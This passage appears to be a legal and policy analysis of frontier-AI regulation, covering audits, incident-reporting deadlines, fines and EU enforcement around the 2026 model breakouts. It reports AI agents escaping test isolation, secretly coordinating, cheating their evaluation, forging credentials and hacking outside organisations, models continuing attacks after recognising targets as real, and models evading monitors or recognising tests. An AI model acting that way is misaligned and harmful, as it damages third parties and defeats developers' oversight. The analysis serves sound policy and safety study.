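In May 2026, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the Illinois audit before a state committee. Private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, the representative argued, according to WTOP.

The objection is weaker against the Illinois Act than against most proposals, because the auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with its own framework. Whether staff ran a promised test is a question of fact. Deciding whether a deviation is "material" takes judgement, but financial auditors make similar decisions about errors in accounts. Companies can also make audits less subjective by writing clearer frameworks. If a framework requires "appropriate" testing without defining it, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate.

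The audit may encourage such vagueness, since it is hard for an auditor to find that a company has broken a vague promise. Gounardes's bill tries to counter this by requiring the verifier to identify unclear passages. Under a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, federally licensed verifiers would check large developers twice a year, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. They would assess whether the developers' frameworks were adequate as well as whether the developers had followed them. TechNet's objection would apply more strongly to assessing adequacy, which needs agreed standards that do not yet exist.

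### Who is qualified, and who pays?

Few organisations are ready to do the Illinois audits. TechNet and three other trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quoted. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) explains that accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but would have to add expertise on frontier models to their methods. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and do not normally certify compliance.

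Malackowski and Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and so stand to gain from audits, see this as a normal stage. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Congress passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 after the stock market crash, and a profession of independent auditors developed around them. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because an engineer in 1894 could see whether a wire caught fire, while nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model would evade its developer's control.

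The shortage is also smaller than it sounds. Only a handful of companies are likely to count as large frontier developers in 2028, so Illinois needs only a few good audit teams. The Act gave them about 18 months to prepare.

Conflicts of interest will be harder to solve because the company chooses and pays its auditor, who will want to be hired again the following year. Illinois bans pay that depends on the audit's result, but its audit rules neither require companies to change auditors periodically nor stop an auditor from joining the company soon after approving it. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit.

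Specialist evaluators may have a different conflict, because many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The Illinois Act forbids only a financial interest, although Malackowski and Malackowski write that it forbids these relationships too. An unpaid research partnership might therefore be legal, but the auditor would have to disclose any conflict in the report. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from government or pooled funds so that they do not depend on any one developer. That would remove the most obvious pressure, and a regulator could reduce what remains by assigning the auditor instead of letting the company choose.

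### What tests cannot show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it has no hidden aims. Even a skilled, independent tester would get the same results from a model that hides an aim during testing as from one that never had it.

Testers can miss sabotage by a model partly because it may be rare. If a model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). Running 50,000 tasks would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if the model can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, even a million tests might reveal nothing. Bengio and colleagues found that models are getting better at recognising tests.

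Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks and found that they often rely on evidence that would require more access than outside testers have. They judged that current methods cannot close this gap for SB 53, but that better access could partly close it for Article 55 of the AI Act. The rating for SB 53 seems harsh, because the law only requires a company to describe and follow its approach to risks that include evading control, not to prove that its model has no hidden aims. The criticism applies better to companies' own conclusions, since a company that states that the risk of sabotage is low is relying partly on the model's good behaviour in tests.

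Developers can reply that safety need not depend on proving a model's good intentions. They can limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, and outsiders can test those controls. This is a good reason to keep using behavioural tests, but it does not fully answer the objection, because OpenAI's Astra could sometimes get past its monitors when researchers told it to.

Seth and Sankarapu propose letting outside testers look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as the pattern that accompanies a lie. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged responses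 would be deceptive. A probe would help a tester decide what to investigate, but a clean result would not prove that the model is honest. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

They also recommend that legal texts limit the weight given to behavioural evidence. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk already offers a modest way to do this. A company may truthfully report that outside testers found no sign of hidden aims, but if it claimed that the tests proved there were none, the attorney general would have good grounds to call that claim misleading.

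## When must accidents be reported, and did the rules catch the model breakouts of 2026?

The state laws give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to report the worst accidents, and the EU's Code of Practice gives them between two and 15 days. None of these deadlines clearly applied when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. California officials said the OpenAI case fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, the New York and Illinois reporting requirements had not taken effect, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models in testing. Most of what the public knows comes from reports the companies chose to publish.

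### What developers must report, and how fast

| Regime | Reportable event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | "Critical safety incident": four kinds of event, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
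| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, closely based on California's definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, closely based on California's definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
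| EU AI Act | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

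The Code has much stricter reporting rules for stolen model weights than SB 53 does. In California, a developer must report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under SB 53 until someone was hurt, while a signatory to the Code would have five days to report it as a cybersecurity breach.

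The Code also requires more information than California's form, which has fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. In California, the developer may file an amended report later but does not have to. Under the Code, a company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and mention any connected near misses.

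None of these reports automatically becomes public. California exempts them from its public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is useful because a company that expected its report to count against it would be tempted to decide that the incident was not serious.

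### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated computers with no internet access. The agents got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They set up an unauthorised message board, shared what they had found, and searched the internet for ways to cheat on the test. The search led them to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

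The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had the answers they needed, but they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them and kept attacking Hugging Face for credit they would have received anyway.

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, reproduced part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services and had broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

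| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and gaining internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the message board and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
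| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

The June alert reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) matters more for the design of reporting rules than the July disclosure does. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its models to the attack, so it would have met every deadline in the table except perhaps the 24-hour one for imminent physical danger. By then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. A report on the June activity could have reached a regulator before the attack, when there was still a chance to prevent it.

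If the law had required such a report, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, ten days before the agents obtained the Hugging Face credentials. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. But in June the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face or hurt anyone, and none of the regimes clearly requires a company to report a near miss alone. A regulator would also have needed staff who could recognise the danger faster than OpenAI's did.

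OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already used such monitors elsewhere, but not on these tests. When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company that doesn't monitor its tests can go a long time without having to report an incident.

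### What Anthropic found when it looked

Incidents can go unnoticed for months. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left them connected.

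The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its test. It eventually recognised that the company was real but kept attacking.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

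Anthropic tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment problem, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had trusted those statements too much. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs of a real environment, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision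 to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

This is a good reason to require updates and a final report, as the Code does. An official who read only the July account would have concluded that Anthropic mainly needed to fix its network settings.

### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report?

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four definitions. The table shows how the law's text, as given in AGORA, applies to the Hugging Face case.

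| SB 53's definition | OpenAI's case | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No known theft of weights and no known injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no sign of harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
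| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no known injuries | No |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents subverted OpenAI's controls; the other conditions are open to dispute | Arguable |

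Whether the last definition applies depends first on the meaning of "deceptive". The agents forged administrator credentials, which is deceptive in the ordinary sense. But they deceived a computer system rather than a person, and most of what they did was closer to breaking in than to lying. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test were not trying to mislead the company. The attorney general could reply that forging a credential is a deceptive technique whatever the motive, and that the agents used it to defeat the developer's own controls.

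The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI much. OpenAI designed the tests to measure whether models could attack a chosen practice target, not whether they would attack OpenAI's own systems. Agents had also started using the message board during training, before these tests began.

The remaining question is whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had a narrow goal, and some refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. But OpenAI publicly called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. That would make it awkward for the company to tell the state that the risk had not materially increased.

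A cautious company could reasonably have filed a report, especially since the form requires far less information than OpenAI later published. Anthropic would have had a stronger case for not filing, because it found no sign that its models had tried to conceal their actions or evade oversight, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

California officials said the hack in OpenAI's case did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, said Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

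Wiener has a point about reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. The incident did not have to kill or injure anyone. The agents' behaviour would fit that wording much better than it fits SB 53's, although OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk increased. New York's original bill had a similar definition, which the state dropped when it adopted California's approach. New York's 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in January, will make reports faster, but it is unclear whether the law would cover another incident like this one.

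### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a company's internal controls. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

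The proposal would fix the most obvious problem by covering stolen data as well as deaths. It would also have required the monitoring that OpenAI had omitted from its tests. But the wording Chen quotes requires companies to look for serious incidents and does not expressly require them to tell the state what they find. Its definition of a serious incident also depends on danger to a third party. The message board OpenAI's staff found in June was inside the company's systems, so the company might have argued that the board did not yet count.

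News reports generally describe the request as a reversal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* is more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not name the bill. Either way, OpenAI had previously warned about the cost of separate state rules and was now asking for an additional one.

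Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports the suspicion that new rules would help OpenAI by burdening competitors that can't afford the same safeguards. An amendment to SB 53 that covered only large frontier developers would spare most start-ups. But the law already requires every frontier developer to report incidents, and extending continuous monitoring to all of them could be expensive.

OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). That left little time to amend SB 53, and no amendment to its incident rules appears to have passed. The next chance to amend them is in December, when legislators can introduce new bills.

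### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers who think the AI Act does not cover the breakouts rely on Article 2(8). As quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was testing its research model and never planned to sell it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have made the exemption argument about both companies' tests.

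The European Commission takes a broader view. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, said in October that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 requires companies to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, and a company must notify the Commission when a model in training is going to cross the compute threshold. Neither duty would make much sense if the law ignored a model until it went on sale. The Code's commitment on serious incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, also applies throughout the life cycle.

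The two readings are partly compatible. Once a company has a model on the market, the Act can cover how the company developed it. The Act is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this a gap, because the Article 55 duties start when a company places a model on the market.

The Commission has at least three ways to argue that the gap does not protect OpenAI:

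- GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before release, so on its wording it does not cover tests of Sol. OpenAI could reply that it had never released a version with so few safeguards, but that is a weak reply, since the Commission's guidelines generally treat later versions as the same model.
- Under the same guidelines, the Commission could treat the research model and a released one as a single model if both came from the same main pretraining run.
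- Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data about a system, so an accidental escape fits poorly.

The argument about Sol seems the strongest because it needs the fewest assumptions. But Sol played a smaller part in the attack, so OpenAI could argue that it has to answer only for that part.

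*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they use internally but never sell. Apollo Research similarly argues that the exemption ends once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. This would matter for a model that writes a company's code every day. It applies less well to the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was still training and testing the research model.

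Even if the Act applied, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it counted as a serious incident. The break-in did not kill anyone or shut down critical infrastructure. The Commission could argue that taking private data infringed fundamental rights or seriously harmed property, but neither argument is certain to succeed. The Code is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report.

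It seems to have told the Commission in time. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these briefings as voluntary. It is unclear whether either briefing contained everything the Code requires in an initial report.

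Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover the risks of models in testing. An amendment would be more reliable than interpreting the current Act to cover those risks, because a company could challenge that interpretation in court.

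### What the companies' own frameworks required

The safety frameworks contained little about telling outsiders. OpenAI said it would take its finished review to its board's Safety and Security Committee and to its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. Both are internal checks, and OpenAI did not say the framework required its public disclosure.

The framework also did not clearly require tighter containment of the July tests. Version 2 requires safeguards during development only for a model that reaches the "Critical" level. OpenAI did not warn about that level until August, and the warning concerned Astra. For less dangerous models, the framework concentrates on safeguards before release, which do nothing to contain a model that escapes during testing.

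OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff who wanted to continue the test in June would have had to show that the alert was false. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

Anthropic said it disclosed quickly in July because it wanted to be timely, and did not cite a duty in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In September it said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. This would make disclosure more predictable, but Anthropic would still write the criteria itself.

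### Law or choice?

Nearly all public information about the summer's breakouts came from voluntary disclosures and investigations. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and announced it. OpenAI then disclosed its role, which prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI with the company's permission, and Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

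These disclosures were unusually detailed. OpenAI published the warning signs it had missed, and Anthropic published a transcript that contradicted its own first explanation. A company trying only to satisfy SB 53 could have sent a state office a few sentences that the public would not have seen. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better than compulsory reporting when a company wants to be open.

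Voluntary disclosure is much less reliable when a company does not want to disclose. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), by a member of the advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents, and calls for standard reporting requirements. OpenAI also had limited room to stay silent, since Hugging Face had already published its own account. Anthropic's decision to disclose is better evidence of good faith because the organisations involved did not know that anything had happened. Nobody can tell how many other developers have had similar incidents that they did not look for or did not disclose.

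The EU's rules have also begun to produce information, though mostly for officials. The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and formally requested more. OpenAI has also filed an incident report with the EU about a separate breakout, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web notes that outside researchers discovered that breakout, not OpenAI or the AI Office. A reporting duty can make a company explain an incident that someone else has found, but a duty to monitor would do more to uncover unnoticed incidents.

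California's reporting system has not yet produced anything public. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and combined form. The first report may leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI accident, because the state decided that the attack did not meet the threshold.

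## What happens to a company that breaks the rules or causes harm?

A large developer that breaks state law risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and can demand that it withdraw a model. None of the state laws gives injured people a new right to compensation, so they have to rely on existing laws, most of which predate AI.

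### The size of the fines

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) allows fines for four failures: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Illinois's *Public Act 0538* adds a fifth, failing to have the yearly audit, and sets a higher maximum fine for violations after the first. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the same two maximums for New York as for Illinois.

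The table compares the fines for a company with annual revenue of 30 billion, in dollars or euros.

| Regime | Maximum fine | Who acts | Maximum as a share of the company's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court | 18 minutes of revenue |
| RAISE Act and Illinois Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through a court | 53 minutes of revenue, for a later violation |
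| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine | €900 million, or 11 days of revenue |
| Company safety frameworks | None, unless a law requires compliance | Nobody | None |

A state fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of this size. One week's revenue would be about $577 million, so a company that skipped a promised test to release a model a week earlier could pay the fine many times over. A public lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine, because it could frighten customers and force the company to hand over internal documents. At the signing of the Illinois Act, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. New York's original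 bill would have allowed fines of $10 million and then $30 million, as PYMNTS reported, and the final Act cut them by 90%.

In California and Illinois, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones can be fined under the laws' penalty sections. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid a serious accident would break California's SB 53 without risking the law's fine. The EU has no such gap. Its maximum fine is €15 million even for a company with no revenue, and rises to 3% of turnover once turnover passes €500 million.

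Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The company has a right to see the preliminary findings and respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must also take account of commitments under the Code of Practice, so signatories might get a lower fine. In California, by contrast, the attorney general does not have to prove carelessness to penalize a company for a missing document, though the company can defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith.

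### How the Commission can escalate

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

1. **Information.** Under European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** Under European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
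3. **Measures.** Under European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a company comply with some of its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** These apply to breaches of the Act and to companies that refuse information, access or a requested measure.

Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing information or access at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for all of these failures. A single limit is sensible because a company with something to hide might otherwise find it cheaper to refuse than to answer.

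The Commission does not have to use its powers in order. It can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", but the wording on withdrawal requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore try to move straight to withdrawal, although a company would surely challenge a decision based on little evidence.

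Withdrawing a model from the EU market also has practical limits. The Commission can stop a company from selling access to a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Withdrawal also would not stop a company from using the model internally in California, and the breakouts of summer 2026 suggest that much of the danger lies in internal use.

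Many cases will probably end in an agreement. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle this way. An agreement could produce safeguards much faster than a fine would, as long as the commitments are specific enough for officials to check.

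### Can a state take a model off the market?

None of the three state laws gives a regulator a power comparable to Article 93. The Illinois Act and SB 53 provide for fines. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The final Act appears to have dropped this power, since BillTrack50's summary describes the Act's penalties as fines.

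The nearest equivalent is the ownership disclosure, which large developers must file to operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. Unlike a licensing authority, the state cannot refuse the disclosure because a model is dangerous. Under the Illinois Act, the fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* reports the same fine for New York.

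An attorney general might still get an injunction under older laws. New York's Executive Law lets its attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly acts illegally, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so California's attorney general could argue that a company that repeatedly releases models in breach of its framework is competing unlawfully. But a judge would decide, probably after months of argument, and might only order the company to follow its framework.

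### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, which is probably right because Mätzler's firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, the start of the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

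On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would not name them because these were simple requests for information and talks were continuing (TecnoAndroid, *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). The safety questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen later said the Commission had asked these developers how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release (interview in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

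The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into treating them as optional. According to Mondaq, EU law distinguishes, for some AI systems, between a simple request, which a company may ignore, and one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models, so the provider must answer or risk a fine.

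The Commission then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic:

- In September, a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure environments in which to test models itself.
- In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named the two companies as recipients of requests.
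- On 6 November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents they had had, which ones had happened in Europe and which models were involved.
- On 24 November, it received their replies, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).
- In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information.

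The November questions show how little the Commission knew. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

Formal proceedings would test the disputed exemption for research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. A company could then argue that the Act gave it no duty to prevent an escape, only to deal with the aftermath. Bloomberg's sources describe a better argument, that the incidents may show the companies failed to assess risk during internal research. This argument fits Article 55, which covers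 risks from a model's development, though the companies could still rely on the exemption.

Any fine is probably years away. Christoph recommends judging the AI Office against the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later. At the same pace, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved will be long obsolete. The Commission has been willing to fine American companies heavily. It fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the EU's digital competition law. Bloomberg notes that new cases could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

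### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk is small, and Christoph judged in May 2026 that the office had far too few resources for its task. Even fewer independent experts were available to test frontier models for it. Christoph cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

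Since then, the office has gained a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which also supports the national authorities. The office also has online tools for complaints and whistleblowing, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Businesses that build products on another company's model have a legal right to complain to the office, and they may notice problems that officials would miss.

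But the office's work has grown too. It now supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. That is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but the office risks relying on questions, which take little effort to send, and rarely carrying out evaluations, which need scarce experts and computing power. A company that expects no evaluation can word its answers carefully without fearing that anyone will check them.

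### The first allegation under SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal duties. In the framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also promised to give each model a risk tier from one to three for each danger.

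OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September. None of the three system cards contained the promised tiers. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The omission looks especially bad because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework is still the basis for its approach to serious risks. It is not publicly clear whether California's attorney general, the only person who can seek the fine, is investigating.

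The case depends partly on what OpenAI promised. If the framework promised only to assign tiers, OpenAI may have done so privately and kept its promise. It would still have to explain why its system cards left out the loss-of-control results, which SB 53 requires transparency reports to summarise. If it never assigned the tiers, it has a harder problem, because it did not do what its own framework said it would.

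OpenAI could reply that its other framework did the same job. This is plausible for weapons and hacking, which both documents cover, but much less so for loss of control. SB 53 also has no provision that makes following most of a framework enough. Its penalty section covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the seriousness of the failure affects only the size of the fine. In Illinois, by contrast, auditors assess only whether a developer has substantially complied.

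SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and harmful manipulation is not one of the listed causes of such a risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that its promise to assess manipulation is not part of the framework that the law enforces, even though both appear in the same document.

The size of any fine would depend on how a court counted the violations. Counting one per release would give three violations and a maximum fine of $3 million. Counting one per missing tier would give 12 violations (3 releases × 4 dangers) and a maximum of $12 million. Under New York's scale, fines for the same 12 violations could reach $34 million if a court treated the last 11 as repeat violations.

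The allegation also shows that SB 53 can reward vague promises. If OpenAI had written that it "may" assign risk tiers, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the next version of its safety framework should promise less.

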